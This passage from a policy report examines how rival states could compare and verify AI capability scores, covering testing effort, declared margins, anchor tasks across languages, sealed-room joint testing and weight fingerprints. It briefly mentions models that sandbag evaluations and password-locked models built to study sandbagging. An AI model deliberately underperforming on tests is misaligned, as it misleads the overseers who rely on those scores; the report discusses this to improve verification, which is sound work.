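Published protocols already cover most of these ingredients, though they generally leave the amounts to the testers. METR's *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) asks testers to read through failed attempts and separate real failures from "spurious" ones, such as refusals or broken tools, which a developer could probably fix easily. This step would be worth adding to the standard above. Someone reading GPT-5.6 Sol's failed games with this distinction in mind might have noticed that the model kept starting again from nothing. But reading logs can still miss the cause of a failure. ARC Prize read failed games closely in May and still attributed the failures to the models' reasoning.

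The AI Security Institute's reports often let readers judge how hard it tried, though it doesn't commit to a fixed level of effort. For Zero Energy, it gave the number of runs and the median cost. A receiving state could use details like these to decide whether a failure was informative, since twelve failed attempts at $400 each are stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability than one failed attempt at $5.

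The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes its members' practices in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Companies have good reasons to avoid fixed quotas for testing effort, since each tests its own models and knows their quirks. In 2025, for example, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss on biology and hacking problems to find out how dangerous others could make it. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered.

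That flexibility suits a company that wants the true answer, and it would suit two states that trusted each other. But rival states need a written minimum for testing effort, or each will suspect the other of stopping as soon as it got a convenient score.

### Objections to a fixed amount of effort

A fixed testing budget quickly becomes too small. In mid-2026, ARC Prize's limit was $10,000 per model. Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded it while playing 55 games at around $180 each, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, even GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run cost more than $17,000, so the old limit would have excluded all of its runs, including those that scored nearly 100%.

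The states could tie the budget to what a human expert would cost, but this works better for some tasks than others. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game, while GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost roughly $475 per game, so a budget based on human pay would have cut the model off almost immediately. For breaking into a hardened company network, such a budget would be generous, because an expert team would cost far more than the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed. Revising the amounts every year is probably simpler. Between revisions, the stopping rule offers some protection because it requires a state to disclose if its score was still climbing.

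Testing models with equal effort can also be unfair. In the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%, according to Faisal. In ARC Prize's overall table, GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.7%. The table doesn't list the setup, but both scores are far above the standard ones, so they presumably come from adapted setups. Which company leads therefore depends on the software around the models.

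The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize answered OpenAI's complaint by saying that uniform settings without provider-specific features keep comparisons fair. But the two sides disagreed about whether the software used an older interface that put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. ARC Prize had also changed its standard prompt around the time it tested Opus 4.8, because the original wording had limited the abilities that GPT and Gemini models showed. If a neutral foundation can tilt a test by accident, rival governments will suspect each other of doing it deliberately.

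Every measure of testing effort favours some models. Equal spending favours models that are cheap to run, and an equal number of tokens favours models that reason concisely. The best solution is to report two scores, as ARC Prize now does. One comes from a common setup and is used to compare the two countries' models. The other comes from the developer's preferred setup and is the better lower bound on capability. If the second score is far higher, the common setup probably suits that model poorly.

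Developers will object that their best elicitation methods are trade secrets. A company's scaffolding and fine-tuning data may have taken years to develop, and a rival that learned how to get 20 more points out of a model could use the method on its own models. This is a strong reason not to publish the methods, but a weaker reason not to use them in a test. In the adapted setup, ARC Prize preserves GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next without being able to read it. Testers can likewise use a secret feature through an interface that hides how it works.

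The states could then declare the amount of effort and keep their methods secret. The receiving state would learn, for example, that experts spent twelve weeks on the setup, but not how skilled those experts were. Only someone who saw the work could vouch for its quality, so this objection can't be fully answered while each state tests its own models.

### Declaring a margin above the score

A state could also admit that its score is probably too low and declare a margin. It might say that its model solved 62% of the tasks and that a determined team could perhaps reach 75%.

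It is hard to know where the 13 points come from. METR's scaffolding added 8 points to GPT-4, OpenAI's two settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the adapted setup added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra. The tests differ too much for their average to be meaningful. People also tend to publish such cases because the gap was surprising, so the typical gap may be smaller.

A better method is to measure part of the gap each time. After the official team has finished, a second team gets the same model and another month. If the first team reached 62% and the second reaches 70%, the state declares 70%. The 8-point improvement shows that the first team missed a good deal, so the margin above 70% should be fairly wide. If the second team gains only one point, a narrow margin is easier to defend, though both teams may have missed the same technique.

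A margin is useful for planning. The agency that protects hospitals and power stations should prepare for a model that solves 75% of the tasks, since underestimating the model would do more harm than overestimating it. Two states could also use a margin to start talks early. If they had agreed to meet once either side's model could solve 80% of the tasks, they could meet when a model's score plus the margin reached 80%.

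The margin can't justify a promise that the model will stay below 75%. It is a guess about what better testers could do with today's methods, so it doesn't cover scaffolding invented later. It may also be too small for a model that sandbags in a way fine-tuning doesn't undo. The margin also can't prove that a state complies with a limit. If the limit is 80%, a score of 62% with a margin of 13 points makes a violation less likely, but the receiving state still has to decide how much to trust that margin. Near the top of the scale, a margin stops making sense because a model that scores 95% can't score 13 points higher on the same test.

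Over time the states could check each other's margins, at least for models that both can test. If later scores stayed within the declared margin for nine out of ten models, the margins would deserve some trust. If later scores exceeded the margin for half the models, the receiving state should widen the next declared margin itself.

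## Comparing scores across languages, test suites and countries

Two states can test their models equally thoroughly and still declare scores that nobody can compare. Suppose country A declares that its best model solves 70% of A's cyberattack tasks, and country B declares that its best model solves 75% of B's. B's higher score may only mean that its tasks were easier.

A direct comparison would work only if at least six things matched:

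| What has to match | What a mismatch can do |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks | One suite may be easier, or may test a different skill |
| Language | A bad translation can make a question unanswerable |
| Grading | One grader may accept a half-finished attack that another rejects |
| Tools | A model with internet access can look up what another has to work out |
| Model version | One copy of a model may run with settings that make it weaker |
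| Statistics | One state may report an average over ten attempts, the other the best of ten |

A network of government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union has studied most of these problems. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The United States and Britain are members, but China is not.

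*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's guide for outside testers from NAAIMES, says testers should always grade every model's answers in the same way, but can use different prompts if the aim is to find out what each model can do. It also warns that two hosting services can offer the same model with materially different capabilities, so a model's name alone doesn't identify what was tested.

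### When several countries tested the same model

In autumn 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Since the model was the same, any large difference between their scores had to come from the testing. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore at first got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

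The teams shared their code and logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and they had set different limits on how long the model could reason. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2%. The American team had given its own result a margin of 0.5 points, but such a margin covers only random variation, not errors made by software that misreads the answers.

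The gap was larger on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, even though nobody had made a mistake. The United States got 82.7 out of 100, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two had used basic ones.

Both gaps are larger than model B's five-point lead in the example above. These teams were also allies who met every week. Rival governments would probably not show each other their code, so they might never find the cause of such a gap, and each might suspect the other of cheating.

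Agreeing on the method beforehand helps. In the next exercise, the teams settled all the prompts for their cyber tests before starting, which made the review faster and the evaluation more robust, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

A third exercise suggests that states needn't agree on every detail of a test. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how British, EU and Australian teams ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, changing the settings one at a time. The choice of puzzle set affected the results most. More randomness in the choice of words lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. Neither new prompts nor the removal of one of the tools made a significant difference.

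The result for tools is weaker than it looks, because a model that lost its Python tool could still run Python from the command line. Settings can also greatly affect scores on other tests, as the memory settings did on ARC-AGI-3. But states could test small changes to the settings before an exchange and write strict rules only for the settings that affect the score.

Grading is harder to standardise when a person or another AI model has to judge the answers. The network's multilingual exercises tested how models handle harmful requests rather than what they are capable of, but capability tests could have the same grading problem. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI grader with human reviewers in ten languages. The two disagreed on 10.6% of the Mandarin answers and 18.9% of the Japanese ones.

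Seah and colleagues found that AI graders and humans disagreed in 15% to 41% of cases when judging agents that used tools, depending on the grader and the language. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin they were stricter. If this also happened in capability tests, an automatic grader would give a model too much credit in English and too little in Mandarin. Hacking puzzles largely avoid the problem, because a program can check whether the model found the hidden text.

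### The same test in English and Chinese

Two countries can use the same test by translating it. OpenAI, for example, has published translations of the American exam MMLU. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tested models on a sample of 228 questions from the Chinese version and on nearly the same questions in English. GPT-4o scored 82% in English and 78% in Chinese, while the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 75% in English and 67% in Chinese. Two history questions in the Chinese version were entirely different from their English counterparts.

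They also gave six of the models 545 questions that came from Chinese exams and so needed no translation. Four of the models show what happened:

| Model | Translated American test | Chinese exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| deepseek-chat (DeepSeek) | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| qwen-max (Alibaba) | 72.7% | 85.1% |
| glm-4.5 (Zhipu) | 61.2% | 57.2% |

GPT-4o scores slightly higher than DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models on the translated test but clearly lower on the Chinese exams. The American government could therefore choose the translated test and the Chinese government the exams, and each could defend its choice as fairer. These models are now old, but newer ones could show the same problem because it comes from the tests.

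It isn't clear why the order changes. Lin and colleagues point out that the two tests cover different subjects in different styles, so the Chinese models may have done better because of the exam content rather than the Chinese it was written in. The third Chinese model, glm-4.5, shows no such advantage.

Mistranslation seems an unlikely explanation, although it does lower scores. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) linked errors in translations into European languages to drops in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points. In one Danish question, a car's stopping distance had become its stopping time. But the errors changed the models' scores more than their ranking, presumably because a mistranslated question lowers every model's score. Translation into Chinese also seems fairly reliable for ordinary exam questions.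 Native speakers who checked 50 machine-translated items for *PISA-Bench* (2025) found 86% free of errors and no serious mistakes in the rest.

Translation damages tasks much more when an agent has to search, use files and return an exact answer. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) describes a task whose correct answer was CUB, the Olympic code for Cuba. The Arabic version had translated the code as the word for a lion cub, so a model with the right answer would fail. After human reviewers corrected the tasks in five languages, scores rose by 11 to 33 points. GPT-5.4's score in Korean rose from 33% to 62%, close to its 67% in English.

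Kim and colleagues work for a translation company. Their reviewers also adapted tasks to local conditions, for example by replacing American highways with Korean ones, so some of the gain may come from the tasks becoming easier. Even so, a state that machine-translated its rival's agent tasks could underestimate its own model by 20 points or more.

Language may matter less for what governments want to know. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) argues that gaps between models on popular multilingual tests reflect maths and factual recall rather than command of the language. This is a flaw in a language test, but a defence ministry cares more about a model's ability in maths than its command of Chinese. States could therefore let each developer choose the language its model does best in, provided speakers of both languages have checked every task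 and its answer.

### A worked example with anchor tasks

Countries A and B can correct for differences in difficulty between their test suites by giving both models some shared tasks, known as anchor tasks. Suppose they agree on 100 anchor tasks, and model A solves 60 while model B solves 50. Model A does better on the shared tasks, even though model B had the higher declared score.

The anchor tasks also show how hard each national suite is. This is easiest to see with odds, the number of successes for each failure:

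| | Anchor tasks | Own country's suite | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60% (odds 1.5) | 70% (odds 2.33) | 1.56 |
| Model B | 50% (odds 1) | 75% (odds 3) | 3 |

Country B's suite is much easier than the anchor tasks, and country A's is only a little easier. If a suite multiplies every model's odds of success by the same factor, model A's odds on country B's suite should be 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, or a score of about 82%. Model B should get about 61% on country A's suite. Epoch AI's index uses a similar method for many models and benchmarks at once.

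However, 100 tasks are not many. With a different 100 tasks of the same kind, luck alone would change both results. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies in this way. For the difference between the two models, it is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = √0.0049 = 0.07

If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of model A's 10-point lead is 7 points. The 95% range for the lead then runs from about −4 to +24 points, so model B could still be slightly better. Two equally good models would score at least 10 points apart about 15% of the time.

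In practice the two models' results are seldom independent, because a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. This makes the comparison more precise. Suppose both models solve 45 of the tasks, only model A solves another 15, only model B solves another 5, and neither solves the remaining 35. The totals are still 60 and 50, but the standard error of the difference falls to about 4.4 points, and model A's lead is probably real. The two states should therefore exchange their results on each anchor task, because if they exchange only the totals, they have to assume the larger error.

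More tasks would help too. If results were independent, the states would need about 200 anchor tasks for a 10-point gap to be twice the standard error, and nearly 5,000 for a 2-point gap. Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones. In the hacking exercise, Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off.

The choice of anchor tasks can also favour one side, and adding more tasks will not fix this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on a test with images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Anchor tasks mostly about coding would therefore make Claude look stronger than Gemini. Language could have a similar effect. The Alibaba model in the table above scored 12 points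 lower on translated questions than on Chinese ones, a gap larger than model A's lead.

A sensible rule would be for each country to write half the anchor tasks, and for both to check whether the models rank in the same order on each half. If the two rankings clearly differ, they shouldn't convert one country's scores into the other's.

### What each country tests for

Anchor tasks can correct for differences in difficulty, but not for differences in what the two national suites measure. Chinese general-knowledge tests partly overlap with American ones. C-Eval, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University and elsewhere released in 2023, has nearly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Some of these, such as physics and law, also appear in the American test MMLU, but the Chinese civil service exam and Mao Zedong Thought do not. Wrong answers in those two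 subjects would lower an American model's C-Eval score without making the model any less dangerous to China.

China's official safety tests are mostly about behaviour. In 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values". The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses. A developer puts test questions to its model, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, so a score of 95% would give a rival almost no information about what the model can do.

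American testers also assess political content. In 2025, the US government's testing centre measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and treated this as a shortcoming. The same answer could therefore pass a Chinese test and fail an American one, so results on political content are not worth exchanging.

The closest Chinese match to American and British tests of dangerous abilities is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI published in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of human control and large-scale persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking as a severe risk in 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross, much like the thresholds of American companies. The framework is voluntary, so it doesn't show what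 the Chinese government would be willing to declare.

Two states may use different tests for the same category. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved some of one company's cyber challenges but never got through Britain's hardest test network, and both results would appear under "cyberattack". To compare scores, the states would have to agree on the kind of task as well as the category.

States could use the network's guide as a first draft for common rules. But China had no part in writing it, and the American member, CAISI (2026), has said it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Chinese officials would probably want to negotiate a new text.

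### Secret tasks

States have good reasons to keep test tasks secret. Once a task leaks, a developer can train a model on it, deliberately or by accident, and the score no longer measures ability. NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. Leaked tasks about weapons or unpatched software could also help attackers.

But secrecy makes a score harder to check. The network's members agree that evaluators should report enough for others to replicate their results, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute. A rival that can't see the tasks can't rerun them, tell whether they are hard, or find faults such as the two mismatched history questions.

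UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a compromise proposed by Canada's institute, in which evaluators would be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as biological or cyber datasets. That may be enough among allies, but a rival would most want to inspect the tasks themselves, and it would still have to take those on trust.

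Anchor tasks worsen the conflict because both sides have to see them. The states could write new ones for each exchange, reveal them on the day of the test, run both models within a day or two and then retire the tasks. Beforehand, each side could hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of its tasks, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word, so that neither could swap tasks at the last minute. This approach wouldn't work for tasks too dangerous to show a rival.

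For secret suites, the states could share models instead of tasks. Each state would run the same open-weight models on its own suite and declare their scores along with those of its own model. If one of these open-weight models scores 55% on country A's suite and 65% on country B's, the same odds calculation converts model A's 70% to about 78% on country B's suite, slightly ahead of model B's 75%. Using several open-weight models from both countries would give a better estimate than using one.

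Country B would then have a rough idea of how hard country A's suite is without seeing any of its tasks. But country B couldn't check whether country A had tested the open-weight models as carefully as its own model. If country A tested them carelessly, they would score too low, making its suite look harder and model A look stronger than they are.

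## Who runs the tests

Country B could stop wondering how carefully country A tested if it ran the tests itself, or at least watched them. But country A would then have to let foreigners near its best model. The two states could leave testing to their own national institutes, form a joint team, or hand the job to a neutral body. These arrangements differ in who controls the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are all anyone needs to run a copy) and in who controls the tasks and results:

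| | National institutes | Joint team | Neutral body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the weights | The developer, at home | The host state, in a room both sides have checked | The host state, unless it agrees to hand over a copy |
| Who holds the tasks | The state that tests | The visitors, until the test starts | The body |
| Who sees the raw results | The state that tests | Both sides, inside the room | The body's staff |
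| Who can object | The rival, after it receives the score | Either side, on the spot | Either state, to the body's governing board |

### National institutes

Governments already test models in the first of these ways, though they don't exchange the scores with rivals. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. It depends on voluntary agreements with companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, also has no legal right to demand a model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, and people in Britain feared that only Washington would review the strongest models. Yet by the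 start of December the institute had tested two new OpenAI models with their safeguards off. The British government's knowledge of a model therefore depends partly on which company built it.

The American government set up a second channel in 2026. In June, an executive order asked companies to let the government preview powerful new models before release. National security agencies can get access to a model for up to 30 days but have no authority to approve or block its launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). On August 3, the White House announced that it had finished the detailed framework. The framework covers models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

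The White House has not disclosed the metrics in its voluntary AI testing framework or the date when companies will start using it (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also won't reveal who has seen the framework (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director still refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

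Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters most for an exchange of scores, because if the framework forbids sharing, an American company couldn't admit British testers without permission, let alone Chinese ones. The secret metrics would also make an American score hard to interpret. The Chinese government has much less reason than Americans do to trust American institutions, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that Americans shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on faith in institutions.

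China has no single counterpart to these institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in early 2025, brings together existing research institutions and represents them abroad. It has no known right to test a company's model before release. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, legally requires companies to register public chatbots and submit a safety assessment before releasing them. It can therefore demand more than CAISI or the British institute can, but the assessments are mostly about content, and the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

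All of these bodies answer to their governments, directly or indirectly. They can still find out what a model can do, and companies will show a domestic institute things they would never show a foreign one. But they will struggle to convince a rival state of their results, because their own ministers may want the numbers to be higher or lower.

### What access private testers get

METR's work for AI companies shows how much a tester's conclusions depend on access. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 through an API, which let it send prompts and receive answers without holding the model's weights. It gave the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests alone.

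For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic gave METR (2026) more:

- ten business days of API access, with the model's reasoning visible
- the model's scores on 212 benchmarks
- answers to a questionnaire about its capabilities and the factors that affect control over it
- an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research and development at Anthropic

METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it knew about earlier models, and ran only a few supplementary tests of its own. The 212 scores came from Anthropic, so METR was in much the same position as a state that receives a rival's declaration. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

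A company's assurances can matter as much as its data. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR listed the statements from OpenAI that it had assumed were true without verifying them. These included that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. A rival state could hardly make the same assumption, because a government that wanted to hide a model's strength would give the same assurances.

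METR has since gained access closer to that of Anthropic's own staff. During its eleven-week study of the company's research, it read a private version of Anthropic's risk report, though Lorica notes that it still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

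Sizov (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»*, a Ukrainian news article, that the METR team has six researchers. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require cuts in narrow categories fixed beforehand. The company compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks.

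A month earlier, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) had criticised that comparison, arguing that METR is too small, that its staff have close social ties to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The promise not to veto reports meets part of this criticism. But nothing announced so far would stop Anthropic from sending METR's staff away, which a bank can't do to its examiners. And however independent METR became, it would still be an American organisation, so a Chinese official would not consider it neutral.

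### The deal between OpenAI and Anthropic

The rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic came close to testing each other's models in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this, and 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese report, summarises the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have tested the other's models through the API for weaknesses and potential dangers, and neither would have kept the other's data. The agreement would have excluded unreleased models.

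OpenAI and Anthropic's talks about testing each other's AI reached the contract stage, but the companies then dropped the deal "for unknown reasons", according to a podcast quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan suggests several obstacles. A tester learns where a competitor's model fails, and it can also collect the model's answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them, a practice called distillation. If the tester reports a danger in writing and the developer releases the model anyway, the report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who has proposed something similar, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous".

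Liability seems the most plausible of these, though this is a guess. The deal covered only models already on sale, so each company could find most of the weaknesses in the other's models as an ordinary customer, and few further secrets were at stake. The two companies had also tested each other's public models for harmful behaviour in 2025 and published the results.

Of these obstacles, liability would matter less to states than it did to the two companies, because no court could make a government pay damages for ignoring a rival's warning. Secrecy would matter far more, because states would want to include unreleased models. If they exchanged results only for models on sale, each would learn little that it couldn't find out by itself.

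### Two states in one room

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem. An inspector who wants to confirm that a container holds a warhead could measure its radiation, but detailed readings would reveal the design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on devices called information barriers, which take detailed readings but show only a green or red light. Britain and Norway later built a prototype together.

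The warhead's owner has to trust that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to trust that the owner hasn't rigged its indicator light. One way to satisfy both is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose some at random to take apart.

With AI, the device would be a computer that takes in one state's weights and the other's tasks and lets out only the results. A test might go like this:

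1. The two states buy more computers than they need. The visitors pick a few at random to take home and examine, and the rest go into a room with no outside connection, under two locks.
2. Both sides inspect the testing software. The host then loads the weights and the visitors load their tasks.
3. The model works on the tasks, and a program grades the answers.
4. Both sides leave with the score and a list of passes and failures.
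5. Together they destroy every drive and memory chip that held weights or tasks.

Nobody could smuggle the model out in the results. A list of passes and failures on 200 tasks contains 200 bits, while a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up eight trillion bits. Destroying the hardware would be expensive but affordable for a government.

Learning why the model failed is harder. The log usually shows this, but it also reveals the visitors' task and the behavior of the host's model. The two sides could read it together in the room, without phones or notes, but they could still remember what they read. The host state's engineers also need to see failed tasks to improve the scaffolding, but practice tasks that both sides may see are enough for that.

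Testing in a sealed room has drawbacks even when everyone behaves well. The model can't use the internet, so the testers would have to rely on a stored copy of some websites, which could lower the score. The visitors would also need to stay for a while, since a single attempt at a hard cyber range can take a model more than 40 hours.

### Remote access and secure hardware

Visitors could avoid the trip by testing over an API, as METR does. The host would keep its weights, but its servers would receive every task, so this works only for tasks that the visitors are willing to reveal. The visitors also couldn't be certain which model had answered. When Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an older model answered about 8% of the tasks in the company's index because of Anthropic's safeguards, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.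 Artificial Analysis could see these substitutions and counted them in the score. A state that wanted a lower score could make the same substitution secretly.

Secure hardware might solve both problems. Some AI chips already support confidential computing, in which the chip encrypts the data it is processing and signs a statement of which software it ran. The host couldn't read the tasks, the visitors couldn't read the weights, and the signature would tie the score to a particular model file. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines this method and five others, including staff interviews and devices that record the traffic between chips. It describes plausible ways to make each one work, but warns that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

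One obstacle they list is that one side may not trust the suppliers. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so China would have reason to fear a hidden weakness in them. Baker and colleagues discuss an alternative, a small cluster of computers that both states can guard. The host could run the full test on its own machines and keep encrypted logs. The shared cluster would then repeat a random sample of the tasks. If the host had altered 10 of 200 results, a check of 40 tasks would include at least one altered result about 90% of the time.

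The check works only if the same model gives the same answer twice. Tiny rounding differences between chips can change one word, and then everything that follows, so an honest host might appear to be cheating. Researchers would first have to make the answers exactly repeatable or agree on how much difference to allow.

### A neutral body

No international organisation tests AI models on behalf of rival states. The network of government institutes doesn't include China, and the scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 assesses research rather than testing models. Existing arms-control bodies show what a neutral tester would need.

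A state without nuclear weapons that signs a full safeguards agreement must declare its nuclear material and admit IAEA inspectors, who weigh the material, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running. States can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did with several experienced ones in 2023, but the agency's board can report a state that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council. AI testers have no such right of entry, and they would have little physical material to measure. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. If that much went missing, it would leave a gap in the state's accounts, but a stolen or hidden copy of a model would not.

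The IAEA also has limited access in the United States and China, the states that would matter most here. Because both have nuclear weapons, they accept its inspections only at civilian sites they offer. Their leading AI models would be more like their warheads, which the IAEA does not inspect, than like a Belgian power station.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the most useful method to copy. When its inspectors send a sample away for analysis, it goes to at least two designated laboratories, which have included laboratories in the United States, China, Russia and Britain. A laboratory keeps its designation by passing regular tests, in which it has 15 days to identify the chemicals in samples from the OPCW and report its results.

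An AI tester couldn't copy the whole system used for chemical weapons samples. Two competent laboratories should agree on whether a sample contains a nerve agent, but two competent AI teams can get different scores because one tried harder. A state can also hand over a few millilitres of a chemical without losing control of its arsenal, whereas sending a model to two laboratories means giving each of them the model.

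Testing the national institutes themselves would work well for AI. The body coordinating the exchange could send each institute the same open-weight model with a hidden ability, like the password-locked models that researchers have built to study sandbagging. An institute that failed to find the ability would have to improve before other states relied on its scores. This would show whether an institute was competent, but not whether it reported its results honestly.

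The organisation behind the nuclear test ban treaty (the CTBTO) runs more than 300 monitoring stations that detect explosions. It sends the data to all its member states and leaves them to judge whether a test took place. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, although the treaty has never entered into force. AI tests produce no tremor to record, but a technical body for AI could similarly start work before states had agreed on much else.

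### Deep access to a rival's model

The best testers switch off the model's safeguards, fine-tune it, use the developer's own software, and read the model's reasoning and the company's internal results. A state would be least willing to give a rival this kind of access. Each testing arrangement therefore involves a trade-off between how good the tests are and how much other states trust them.

A neutral body with deep access could in theory provide both, but it would also collect every leading developer's secrets in one organisation. States have reason to worry about that. In 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Secure hardware is a better long-term answer because nobody would have to see the secrets, but states can't rely on it until someone has built it and tried hard to break it.

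For now, the most realistic option is probably for each national institute to do the deep testing and for a joint team to check the results in a sealed room. Suppose a state declares that its model solves 62% of a set of tasks, and the joint team, with limited access to the model, measures 70% on equally hard tasks. Limited access should lower a score, so this result would be a strong sign that the institute had tested badly or the state had lied.

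The check would miss a smaller lie. A model might be able to reach 80% while the visitors managed only 55%, because the sealed room had no internet and the host withheld its best scaffolding. A false declaration of 62% would then pass. How much a state can hide therefore depends on the gap between deep and limited testing. The two states could narrow that gap by letting the host's engineers bring their scaffolding into the room in a form the visitors can use but not read. But a host that wanted a low score could have its engineers bring a poor version, and the visitors would have trouble proving it.

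## Showing that the declared models are the strongest

A joint team in a sealed room can test only the model that the host brings. The host might bring a different model from the one it declared, or it might bring the declared model and withhold a stronger one. Cryptography can show fairly reliably that the tested model is the declared one, but it is much harder to show that the host has no stronger model.

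### Fingerprints of the weights

The kind of fingerprint that could protect secret test tasks also works for a model's weights. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns the file of weights into a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single weight gives a different one. There is no publicly known practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint, or to work back from the fingerprint to the weights. A state can therefore give a rival the fingerprint without revealing the model.

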